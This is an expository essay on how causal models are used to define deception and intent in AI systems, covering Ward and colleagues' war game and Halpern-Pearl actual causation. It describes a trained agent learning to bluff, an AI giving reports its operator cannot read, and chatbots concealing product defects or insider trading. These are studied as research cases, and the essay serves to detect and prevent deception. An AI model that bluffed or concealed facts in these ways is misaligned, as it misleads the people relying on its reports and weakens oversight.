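# How verdicts of deception and intent in AI systems depend on the causal model chosen

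## Causal models and the definition of deception

In ordinary speech, to deceive someone is to lead them on purpose into believing something false. AI safety researchers have tried to define deception formally, so that people who disagree about whether an AI system deceived a user, or intended some outcome, have something to check besides their intuitions. One line of work bases its definitions on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that specify how each depends on others, and people use it to work out what would happen if some of the variables changed. Before anyone can apply the definition, someone has to build the model by choosing the variables, how finely to divide them, which ones represent the system's decisions, and what the system knew when it made them. Different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour.

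### Variables, equations and interventions

In a primer for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers apply causal models to AI safety, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain the basics using a model with three variables: rain, sprinkler and grass. The model has two equations. The sprinkler is on whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Rain has no equation because its value is set outside the model. Variables like rain are called exogenous, and variables with equations are called endogenous.

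The accompanying diagram has three words, with "rain" at the top, "sprinkler" at the lower left and "grass" at the lower right. Arrows run from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass, and from sprinkler to grass. An arrow from A to B means that A appears in B's equation.

An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Switching the sprinkler off by intervention replaces its equation with the value "off" and removes the arrow from rain to the sprinkler. The grass keeps its equation. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is off can infer that it must be raining, and so that the grass is green, but someone who turns it off learns nothing about the weather by doing so.

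On a day when the sprinkler is running and the grass is green, we can ask whether the grass would still be green if someone had kept the sprinkler off. We first infer from the running sprinkler that it is not raining. We then set the sprinkler to off and leave the weather unchanged. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass equation gives grass that is not green, so the answer is no. The definitions of belief, intention and deception below all rest on questions of this form about what an agent would have done. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version, in which all the randomness is in the exogenous variables and every other variable is a fixed function of the variables with arrows into it.

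### Decisions, utilities and information links

The model so far has no agent with goals. If a Mr Jones controls the sprinkler, the graph keeps its three variables, but two of them get labels. The sprinkler becomes a decision variable, whose value Mr Jones chooses. The grass becomes a utility variable, which measures how well things go for him. The arrow from rain to sprinkler becomes an information link, usually drawn as a dashed or dotted line, showing that Mr Jones knows whether it is raining when he decides. Rain is therefore one of his observations. A causal model with these markings is an influence model.

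Mr Jones's policy, which maps what he observes to what he does, now serves as the sprinkler's equation. His best policy is to run the sprinkler when it is dry; when it rains, his choice makes no difference. Once he chooses a policy, the influence model becomes an ordinary causal model again, and one can intervene on it as before. But somebody has to label the decisions and utilities, because a plain causal graph does not distinguish them from other variables. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates this by setting such a graph beside an influence diagram.

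A causal model with several agents is called a causal game. The primer adds birds to its lawn example. Mr Jones sometimes sows new grass, and the birds would like to eat the seed, but from a distance they can see only whether the sprinkler is running, which is more likely when the grass is new. The diagram has an information link from the sprinkler to the birds' decision but none from the seed, because the birds cannot see the seed.

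Each agent's best policy may now depend on the other agents' policies, so people who analyse such games usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

### Three conditions for deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's account, on which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They put this into a causal game with a signaller S and a target T. Let φ be a proposition about the values of some variables, such as "S is strong". Then S deceives T about φ if

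1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition of deception depends mostly on the meaning of "believes" and "intends". Ward and colleagues define both by behaviour to avoid the argument over whether AI systems have minds.

In this definition of deception, belief means what philosophers call acceptance. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. To test this, the modeller adds an information link from φ to the agent's decision, works out what the agent would do with that knowledge, and compares the result with what the agent does without it. The second condition is needed to exclude agents that would act the same way whether φ was true or false. A man who carries an umbrella every day would carry it whether he knew that rain was coming or knew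 that it was not, so his umbrella is no evidence that he believes it will rain.

As for intention, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about was the reason for its decision, and the sign of this is that the agent would have decided otherwise had the outcome already been secure. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate it with Alice, who waters her plants so that they grow. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would not bother; hence she intends their growth. (The exact definition has further clauses, about agents with several reasons at once and about which circumstances an intention covers.)

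### The war game

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a small game with two players, S and T. S is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S observes its own strength, but T does not. S then defends or retreats, and T sees which before choosing whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or for not attacking a strong S, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

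| S's type and act | T attacks | T holds back |
|---|---|---|
| strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

Ward and colleagues examine a Nash equilibrium in which S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Because S defends whatever its type, T learns nothing from seeing S defend, and S is still strong with probability 0.9. T earns 0.9 on average by holding back and would earn 0.1 by attacking. S earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 by always defending. The honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak would earn S 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because T attacks whenever S retreats. S would earn only 0.1 by always retreating, and 0.2 by retreating when strong and defending when weak.

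Whether a weak S deceives T about the proposition "S is strong" depends partly on what T believes. If T had an information link from S's type, T would attack exactly when S is weak. T in fact holds back in every round, just as it would if it knew that S was strong, so T believes that S is strong. This belief is false in one round in ten.

The test of whether S intends T not to attack compares S's policy of always defending with the honest policy. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) works through the same game and states this alternative explicitly. The two policies differ only when S is weak, which happens one time in ten. Bluffing then earns 2 and honesty earns 1. If T were guaranteed not to attack a weak S, whatever S did, honesty would earn 3 in that case as well. Its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0, more than the 2.9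 from always defending, so S would give up the bluff. S therefore bluffs to keep T from attacking, which means that S intends T's decision.

The remaining requirement is that S itself does not believe "S is strong". Ward and colleagues argue for this from S's behaviour, not from the fact that S can see it is weak. S defends whether it is strong or weak, and an agent whose behaviour does not respond to a proposition does not believe it in the sense of acceptance. This gives the right result for a weak S. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that a strong S that always defends does not believe it is strong, even though it observes its own strength. This causes no problem in this game, because T's belief is then true and there is no deception. But acceptance clearly captures less than the everyday notion of belief.

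When S is weak, all three conditions hold, so the verdict is that S deceives T. If S were honest, T could attack exactly when S's army is weak and get an average payoff of 1.0, instead of the 0.9 it gets when S bluffs.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks the conditions in every possible setting of the game and reports deception if they all hold in any one setting. An agent they trained on the war game without any safeguard learned to bluff. When they used the program during training to reject deceptive policies, the agent learned the honest policy instead. These are toy games with a single round and with T's policy fixed in advance, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every setting may become intractable in larger games. The program takes as given the causal game, the policies of both agents, the proposition, and a reference policy for judging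 S's intention, so its verdict of deception depends on them.

### Misleading without deceiving

Ward and colleagues give two cases that a definition of deception has to exclude, because in both, one party misleads another without deceiving them.

In one example, a submarine S honestly tells another submarine T where a minefield lies, but T receives a noisy version of the message and ends up with a false belief. Two of the three conditions for deception hold, because T's belief is false and S does not share it. The third condition, intention, is not met because S wanted to influence where T went but did not intend to cause the false belief or the course T took because of it.

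In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The player believes the ball was in, as the umpire intended. But the umpire shares this false belief, since the umpire acts as though the ball were in and would have called it out on learning that it was out. The call is therefore a mistake, not deception.

The 2023 definition added the intention condition. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had defined an incentive to deceive without reference to belief or intention. Roughly, S has such an incentive if T's decision would have been different had S played some policy other than its best one, if S would lose this influence once T could see the truth, and if T would in fact act differently on seeing it. S need not gain anything from the influence. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the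 AI researcher Paul Christiano, an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. Because it is rewarded for accuracy, it reports in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, so the operator has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Under the 2023 definition, it does not deceive, because its reward does not depend on the operator's guess and so the guess cannot have been its reason for reporting this way.

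Other researchers prefer to leave intention out. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as a signal that systematically induces false beliefs in a receiver and thereby changes the receiver's actions to the signaller's advantage. This definition has a practical benefit, since people can test for deception by experiment without first settling whether a model has mental states. Defenders of the older philosophical view will reply that it blurs the difference between a liar and a faulty instrument. That dispute is about which definition to adopt, whereas the choice of causal model raises a separate difficulty that remains even after everyone has agreed on the three conditions.

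### What the modeller chose

The war game looks like a description of a situation, and it is one, but somebody settled a good deal in writing it down.

A modeller must choose which variables to include. The war game model has five: S's type, two decisions and two utilities. It has no variable for a scout who might report to T, and none that separates T's order to attack from the attack itself. An agent can intend only outcomes for which the model has a variable, so leaving out a variable, or inserting one between two others, might change the verdict on what S intended. The same issue arises in defining honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own causal model, given what the agent observes. They assume that the agent's model and the true one contain the same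 variables, and leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

The modeller also chooses which values each variable can take. In the war game, an army is either strong or weak. If the modeller had allowed for a middling army, "S is strong" would be false more often, and T's willingness to hold back might no longer show that T believed it. Two observers can also classify the same thing differently. In a comment under the primer, a reader imagines a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which a person sees as violet but a colour sensor does not. The reply is that the person and the sensor measure colour differently, so they are not measuring the same variable.

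A causal model must also specify what the decision is and whose it is. S clearly decides whether to defend, but the decision is harder to identify in a language model. A language model computes scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a separate step then picks one, often partly by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that potential deceit shows in the ordering of the scores and not in the words that come out, since chance can pick a false answer that the model scored below the true one. In the extreme case, a machine tosses two coins, one for whether it will trade on inside information and one for whether it will admit to it. A quarter of the time it outputs the statement that it will trade and will not admit it, though nothing in the machine selected the concealment for its effect on anybody. Whether there is a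 choice for which the system could have had a reason might depend on whether the decision variable stands for the scores, the chosen token or the whole reply.

The verdict depends just as much on what the agent observes in the model. The tennis umpire is not judged deceptive because the model includes a variable for the umpire's imperfect view of the ball, with an information link from that view to the call. If the link ran from the ball itself, the model would describe an umpire who made the same call knowing it was wrong. The verdict can also depend on whether the model represents the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues allow for both. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who is convinced that his linesmen have taken bribes. He disregards their report that a goal was onside and disallows the goal, although their reports are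 always correct. His call is honest in a model of his beliefs, but in a model of the facts he had all the information he needed and still made the wrong call.

Finally, the verdict on intent depends on which policies are compared. In the war game, S's intention was found by comparing its bluff with the honest policy. Comparing the bluff with always retreating gives a different result. If T were guaranteed not to attack, always retreating would yield 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than the 2.9 from bluffing. S would therefore still defend, so the wish to avoid an attack no longer explains its choice by itself. The modeller may also have a choice of which policy to judge, if they derive it from the game instead of observing a system play. The war game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which S always retreats and T attacks only armies that defend. In this equilibrium, a weak S does what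 an honest one would do, and T does not attack but still believes that S is strong.

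## What makes a causal model apt

The program that Sahbane and colleagues wrote returns a verdict of deception only after someone has supplied a causal game. Philosophers found the same dependence on a model when they tried to define an actual cause. An actual cause is a particular event that causes another, as opposed to a kind of event that tends to produce an effect. Truancy leads to poor results in general, but Cory's skipping class on Wednesday is an actual cause of her missing the test. Actual causation matters for deception because a deceiver, on Carson's account, causes the false belief. The debate about actual causes is also where philosophers have worked hardest on which models one may use.

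### A recipe and a stock of models

Jenn McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* distinguishes two parts that any theory of actual causation built on causal models needs. The recipe specifies what must hold in a model for one event to count as a cause of another, and the account of aptness specifies which models one may apply the recipe to. A recipe alone yields only claims of the form "c caused e in this model", so two people who model the same events differently can both follow it correctly and still disagree.

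A theorist must also decide what to do when apt models conflict. Many philosophers count something as a cause if it is one in at least one apt model, so they need grounds to exclude models that show causes where there are none. Ned Hall requires all apt models to agree, so he has to exclude models that miss real causes.

A causal model is apt or inapt only under an interpretation, which assigns an event or state of affairs to each value of each variable. The same equations may describe a forest fire under one interpretation and a poisoning under another. A modeller applies the three conditions for deception to a causal game, so these conditions also need an account of which games the modeller may use.

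### The Halpern-Pearl recipe

Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have started the fire. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, so by this test the lightning was not a cause. By the same reasoning, neither was the match, so the test finds no cause for the fire.

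The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by asking whether the outcome would depend on the candidate cause if certain other things had been different. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005. Take a model whose exogenous variables have their actual values. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if

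1. X = x and φ both actually occur;
2. one can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W, and find another value x′ for X and values w for the variables in W, such that
   - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w prevents φ;
   - (b) with X at its actual value x, φ still occurs when one sets any or all of the variables in W to w and holds any of the other variables in Z at their actual values;
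3. no smaller part of X = x satisfies clauses 1 and 2.

Z is roughly the path from cause to effect, and W is everything off that path. Clause 2(a) is the but-for test, except that it allows changes to W. Clause 2(b) limits those changes, because the outcome must not depend on X only because W was changed. Clause 3 matters when X stands for several variables. It excludes unnecessary ones, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause of the fire.

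In the fire model, F = max(L, M), where F, L and M are 1 if there is a fire, lightning or a dropped match respectively, and 0 otherwise. To test whether the lightning is a cause, we put M in W and set it to 0. With L at 0 there is no fire, which satisfies 2(a), and with L at 1 there is a fire whether or not the match is dropped, which satisfies 2(b). So the lightning is a cause, and by the same steps so is the match.

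### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Most people still say that her throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

The simplest model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). This equation has the same form as the fire equation, so the recipe makes both throws causes. It can't treat them differently, because they play identical roles in the model. The same model would also fit a case where both rocks struck at once.

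Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations become

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Billy's rock now hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. When both throw, Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1) and Billy's does not (BH = 0). To test whether each throw is a cause, we put the other throw in W and set it to 0.

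| Test | Settings | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy, clause 2(a) | ST = 0, BT = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy, clause 2(b) | ST = 1, BT = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy, clause 2(a) | BT = 0, ST = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, clause 2(b) | BT = 1, ST = 0, BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw passes the test because whenever she throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters. Billy's throw fails in the last row. BH lies on the path from his throw to the bottle, and its actual value is 0. Clause 2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is held at 0, but with Suzy's throw removed, it does not. No other way of dividing the variables makes Billy's throw pass.

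In cases of preemption, one potential cause forestalls another. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that, in general, to show which one was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value would have been different if the other had been the cause. For example, a lawyer arguing that A's shot killed the victim, and not B's, points to the side on which the bullet entered.

Everything the three-variable model implies about throws and shattering is true, but it still gives the wrong cause, so truth is not enough to make a model apt.

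### Criteria for values and variables

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once someone has chosen the variables, it is an objective matter which equations are correct, because the equations describe what interventions would do. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but people can criticise a choice that leads to wrong, misleading or incomplete predictions about interventions. Philosophers agree on three criteria for choosing variables and dispute several more.

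**The values of a variable must be mutually exclusive.** Suppose we replaced SH and BH with a single variable, equal to 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This would break the rule, since both rocks could hit (or neither). The bottle shatters at either value of the new variable, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency, and her throw no longer counts as a cause. Everyone accepts the criterion, but there is no agreed account of what makes two events exclusive. According to the second part of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer appeal to logical and metaphysical relations, while James Woodward has a longer list that includes definitions, mathematics and the relation of parts to wholes.

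A variable's values must be **exhaustive**, meaning that they cover every way things could have gone. For example, some soldiers always obey the highest-ranking officer present. A sergeant and a major both order them to march, and they march. If each officer's variable has only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order", the model cannot represent conflicting orders, or the rule that the major's order prevails. Adding a third value, "gives some other order", fixes this. How many values are enough depends on the rest of the model. If a stuck door opens only to a hard shove, the variable for the push needs two values, one for a hard shove and one for anything less. If the model also includes an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs three: no push, a light push and a hard shove.

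It is hard to know when to stop adding values to a variable. Bell peppers come in purple, green, yellow, orange and red, and McDonald asks whether a variable for a pepper's colour must also include the rest of the visible spectrum.

**Distinct variables.** Different variables must stand for things that are independent in logic and in meaning, and none of these things may be part of another. If Martha had not said "hello", she could not have said "hello" loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with a variable for each would allow an intervention that makes Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". David Lewis's earlier theory of causation, which did not use causal models, included a similar rule. More recently, Friend and Blanchard have argued that causal relations can hold between things that also depend on each other in non-causal ways. In *Causal Models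 and Causal Relativism*, McDonald therefore calls her own account of distinctness tentative.

Woodward and others ask that a model's variables be **independently manipulable**, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever values the others take. Variables for "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track" break this rule if there is only one train. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend replacing them with variables for whether each track is blocked, which can vary independently. McDonald thinks the rule follows from distinctness once we settle what counts as possible, in which case it adds nothing new. Zhong defends a weaker version.

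**Serious possibilities.** A gardener neglects some plants and they die. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, yet few people would say that she caused their death. Blanchard and Schaffer, Hitchcock and Woodward would all keep far-fetched possibilities like this out of the model, so the Queen would not count as a cause.

The objection is that "serious" may mean only "what people take seriously", and psychological evidence suggests that it often does. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told subjects about a university department that let administrative assistants take pens from the office but forbade professors to do so. Subjects were more inclined to say that a professor had caused a later problem by taking a pen than that an assistant had. If the criterion follows judgments like these, then what caused what depends partly on office rules. Halpern and Hitchcock accept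 that consequence, but McDonald resists it.

**Enough structure.** A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then decides not to poison it. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the fire, so the recipe counts the antidote as a cause of survival, although there was no poison for it to counteract. No recipe that uses only the equations can treat the two cases differently.

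Halpern and Hitchcock respond by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal and letting clause 2(a) use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. This is meant to exclude the world with only poison in the coffee, but it does so only if that world ranks as less normal than the actual one, which has only antidote. In the ranking they give, the two worlds rank equally, so the poisoned world qualifies and the antidote is again a cause. They admit that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every relevant alternative.

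Blanchard and Schaffer instead require a model to include the "essential structure" of the situation. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that this leaves unclear which structure is essential, and proposes Evident Mediation as a replacement. Her criterion depends on how the equations change when we insert a variable between a cause and its effect. If Suzy alone throws and we insert "her rock hits", shattering now depends directly only on the hit. Such a variable fully mediates, and a modeller can safely omit it. If we insert "the antidote neutralises the poison" into the poisoning model, survival depends on neutralisation but still depends directly on whether there was poison. This variable only partially mediates, and Evident Mediation requires the model to include it.

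Adding neutralisation gives the poisoning model the same structure as the longer rock model. If we hold fixed that no neutralisation actually took place and imagine poison in the coffee, the victim dies with or without the antidote, so the antidote fails clause 2(b) just as Billy's throw did. The criterion also explains what was wrong with the three-variable rock model, since "Billy's rock hits" partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering. The criterion is an improvement because it replaces an appeal to what is normal with a test on the equations.

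The criterion also has limits. In a variant of the story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because she has seen the bodyguard spill antidote into it. Some philosophers deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, since it also prompted the threat. Adding neutralisation to the model does not yield that verdict, and McDonald is inclined to accept the antidote as a cause here.

The variables that Evident Mediation requires also depend on those the modeller has already included. If nobody has administered an antidote and the model has no variable for one, neutralisation would not depend on the poison, so the criterion does not require a variable for it. This keeps models finite, but the modeller still chooses which variables to start with. It can also be hard to know whether a partial mediator is missing. McDonald suggests checking partly by whether the model matches our intuitions,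 and concedes that this is not ideal. A person who dislikes a verdict can always suspect a missing variable, though McDonald would require them to identify it.

Other proposals have won less support. A rule that variables must describe intrinsic features would exclude "my being such that Socrates died in Athens", which might otherwise count as a cause of Plato's grief. But it would also exclude Xanthippe's becoming a widow, which could well have caused her grief. Many philosophers want verdicts to stay the same when variables are added to a model, but few treat this as a separate criterion, and most expect it to follow from another.

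### The train and the two tracks

An engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. McDonald uses this case to argue that even a model's accuracy is relative to something the situation does not supply. *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* develops her argument in full.

1. An apt model must at least be accurate, which means that it implies only true things about the situation.
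2. A model is accurate only if its values are exclusive and exhaustive, its variables are distinct, and its equations hold.
3. Whether two events are exclusive or distinct depends on whether both could have occurred.
4. Whether both could have occurred depends on which facts one holds fixed. If there is only the one train, it cannot occupy both tracks, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" must be two values of one variable. If there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied, so they need separate variables.
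5. Neither the situation nor the model settles which facts to hold fixed.

A model is therefore accurate only relative to a modal profile, which is a specification of the ways the situation could have gone.

Whether throwing the switch caused the train's arrival depends on how the model represents the tracks. If one variable represents which track the train takes, the train arrives whatever its value, so throwing the switch did not cause the arrival. If each track has its own variable, we can hold the right track empty, as it actually was, and suppose that the engineer had not thrown the switch. Then neither track has a train and the train does not arrive, so throwing the switch was a cause.

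Whether a model's equations are true is relative in the same way. A pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we assume the chip must be one of those two colors, but false if it could have been any shade of red.

McDonald concludes that causation is relative, in that one event causes another only given a modal profile. She calls this thesis causal relativism. In her example, a prince promises to water a plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only during the fifteen minutes when the palace serves biscuits, and the two rooms are twenty minutes apart. On her view, eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout, but not given that he could have done both.

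McDonald doubts that a complete model of everything that could happen is possible. If it were, it might be accurate without qualification, and the relativity would come only from using small models. She cites Hausman, Stern and Weinberger's example of a cylinder of gas under a piston. When the piston is locked, its position fixes the volume of the gas, and the volume helps to fix the pressure. When the piston moves freely, the weight on it fixes the pressure, and the pressure helps to fix the volume. No single set of equations covers both cases. A model that admitted every physical possibility would also make almost everything a direct cause of almost everything later. A car parked near Seattle in 1932 could in principle have travelled through a wormhole and prevented the COVID-19 pandemic, so the fact that it was parked would count as a direct cause of the pandemic.

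Others would use serious possibilities to pick out the right profile. McDonald replies that nobody has defined "serious" without drawing on human interests or giving up some of our causal intuitions. She accepts, as a drawback of her own view, that there is no single correct answer to what caused what. Once the profile is fixed, though, the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion.

It is hard to deny that we need a modal profile as well as the situation, since the criteria of exclusivity and distinctness use the word "could". Halpern and Hitchcock replace the occupied tracks with blocked ones, but this only changes the question to whether a track could have been blocked. The further argument for relativism about causation is weaker, because it relies on the failure of every attempt so far to single out the right profile, and a better theory of events might succeed.

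### Models for judging deception

The criteria rule out some natural models of an AI system. For example, a variable for a chatbot's reply with only the values "true" and "false" is not exhaustive, because it leaves out refusals. It also gives the same value to a straightforward true answer and a true answer chosen to mislead. These flaws matter because the test of intention compares what the system did with something else it could have done.

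Distinctness rules out separate variables for a lie and for the statement that is the lie, just as it rules out separate variables for Martha's two hellos. It also rules out a more tempting model, which treats the system's belief and the artificial neurons that realise it as separate causes of the reply. Nobody could remove the belief while leaving the neurons unchanged, so a modeller can use either variable but not both. In the human case, McDonald notes that some philosophers regard a decision to raise one's arm as distinct from the underlying brain activity, but she thinks this is arguably not the kind of distinctness that causal analysis needs. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem because their causal games contain no variable for belief. They work out beliefs from the agents' policies instead.

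Excluding far-fetched possibilities from a causal model has mixed effects. To test S's intention in the war game, we consider what S would do if T were certain not to attack even after seeing a weak army retreat. A modeller who allowed only likely combinations of events could not run this test and would miss the bluff. Deception by omission, however, seems to require some such restriction. A shopping assistant that fails to mention a product's defect may have misled the buyer, but the equations also count the silence of every other chatbot that could have mentioned it as a cause, just as they count the Queen's failure to act.

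A causal model needs enough structure to handle cases where a user has more than one source of error. Suppose that an assistant makes a false claim, and the user is satisfied and never opens a web page that makes the same claim. In a model with variables only for the assistant's claim, the page's claim and the user's belief, both claims are causes of the false belief. Adding a variable for whether the user reads the false claim on the page fixes this. The user reads it there only if the page makes the claim and the assistant has not already satisfied the user. This variable corresponds to "Billy's rock hits", and with it, only the assistant's claim counts as a cause.

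What the modeller holds fixed affects which alternatives count as possible. Suppose an operator has instructed a chatbot never to discuss a product's defects, and the chatbot tells a customer that there are none. If the modeller holds the instruction fixed and assumes the chatbot always obeys it, the only alternative may be a refusal to answer. If the modeller allows that the instruction could have been different, or that the chatbot could have disobeyed it, honest disclosure is also an alternative. The choice of alternative can change the verdict on intention, as it did in the war game.

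## How adding variables can reverse a causal verdict

In the example of the user who never opens the misleading web page, adding one variable meant that the page's claim no longer counted as a cause of the false belief. Adding a second variable might make the claim a cause again, and adding a third might reverse the verdict once more. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the Halpern-Pearl definition such reversals can continue forever, even if every added variable preserves everything the smaller model implied.

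### Conservative extensions

Some ways of adding variables amount to cheating. Suppose we give the longer rock model a second route from Billy's throw to the bottle, which works even when his rock does not hit. His throw becomes a cause, but only because the new model describes a different situation. Halpern therefore looks at conservative extensions. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if

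1. the two models have the same exogenous variables, and M′ includes all of M's endogenous variables;
2. for every setting of the exogenous variables, each endogenous variable X of M takes the same value in M′ as in M, however one sets M's other endogenous variables.

A conservative extension of a causal model adds variables without changing the result of any experiment on the old ones. Halpern compares this to looking through a better magnifying glass. The five-variable rock model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, because the bottle shatters for the same combinations of throws in both.

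Halpern shows that in a conservative extension every statement about interventions on the old variables keeps its truth value. The but-for test therefore never changes its answer. The Halpern-Pearl test can, because clause 2 has us search through all ways of dividing and setting the endogenous variables, and each new variable enlarges the search. (The definition of intention may also require a search over sets of variables, so this result does not automatically protect it.)

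### A verdict that alternates without end

Halpern's construction begins with a model M₀ that has two endogenous variables, A and B. Both are 1, and neither affects the other. In the poisoning case, A = 1 means that the bodyguard puts in the antidote, and B = 1 means that the victim survives. M₀ has no variable for poison. Setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1 in M₀.

We now add a variable X₁, which is 1 if the assassin leaves the coffee alone, as she does, and 0 if she poisons it. The new equation is B = max(A, X₁), so B is 0 only when A and X₁ are both 0. Intervening on A alone still leaves B at 1, so the extension is conservative. But we can now put X₁ in W and set it to 0. If A is 0, the victim then dies, which satisfies clause 2(a). If A is 1, the victim lives whether X₁ is 0 or 1, which satisfies 2(b), so the antidote now counts as a cause of the victim's survival.

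Next we add Y₁, with the equation Y₁ = X₁. Now B is 0 in two cases:

- A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0
- A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁

As long as Y₁ follows X₁, the second case never arises and B behaves as before, so this extension is conservative too. To make B depend on A, X₁ and Y₁ must both be 0. Clause 2(b) then fails, so the antidote is no longer a cause. If only X₁ is in W, we return A to 1, keep X₁ at 0 and hold Y₁ at its actual value of 1. X₁ and Y₁ now differ, so B is 0. If both are in W, clause 2(b) also requires us to check the case where only Y₁ is set to 0, and B is again 0.

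| Model | Variable added | B is 0 when | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | never | no |
| M₁ | X₁ = 1 | A = X₁ = 0 | yes |
| M₂ | Y₁ = X₁ | A = X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | no |
| M₃ | X₂ = 1 | A = 0 and either X₂ = 0 or X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | yes |

In M₃, X₂ plays the same role as X₁ in M₁. Adding a variable Y₂ would cancel its effect, and further variables could keep reversing the verdict indefinitely. The construction works for any two unrelated facts.

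Y₁ is artificial, but adding more natural variables can also reverse a verdict. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake in which a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and is on whenever at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. In the simple model, the first switch's position is a cause of the light, because if we move the second switch to 1, the lamp is on with the first switch at 1 and off with it at 0. This verdict seems wrong, since the first switch's actual position matches neither of the others.

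One remedy is to add a variable for each position, recording whether two or more switches share it. The first switch is then not a cause, because no two switches were actually at 1. But the lamp's rule can equally be stated as "the lamp is on exactly when at least one position is unused." If we instead add variables for "no switch is at −1", "no switch is at 0" and "no switch is at 1", the first switch is a cause again. Both models are conservative extensions of the same simple model, but they give opposite verdicts.

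Halpern answers that the two models describe the lamp as working in different ways. A modeller who adds a variable must allow for interventions on it, and a real lamp's wiring might show which variables could be set separately. But he also accepts variables that have no physical counterpart and only help people structure a story. If neither set of variables has a physical counterpart, the lamp itself gives no reason to prefer either model.

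### What a ranking of normality can guarantee

Halpern calls the alternation theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Causal judgments ought to change with such learning. After a while, though, most features people haven't noticed will matter only in very unusual circumstances, because people would have noticed the others sooner. The first reversal above depends on supposing that X₁ was 0, which Halpern regards as an abnormal value.

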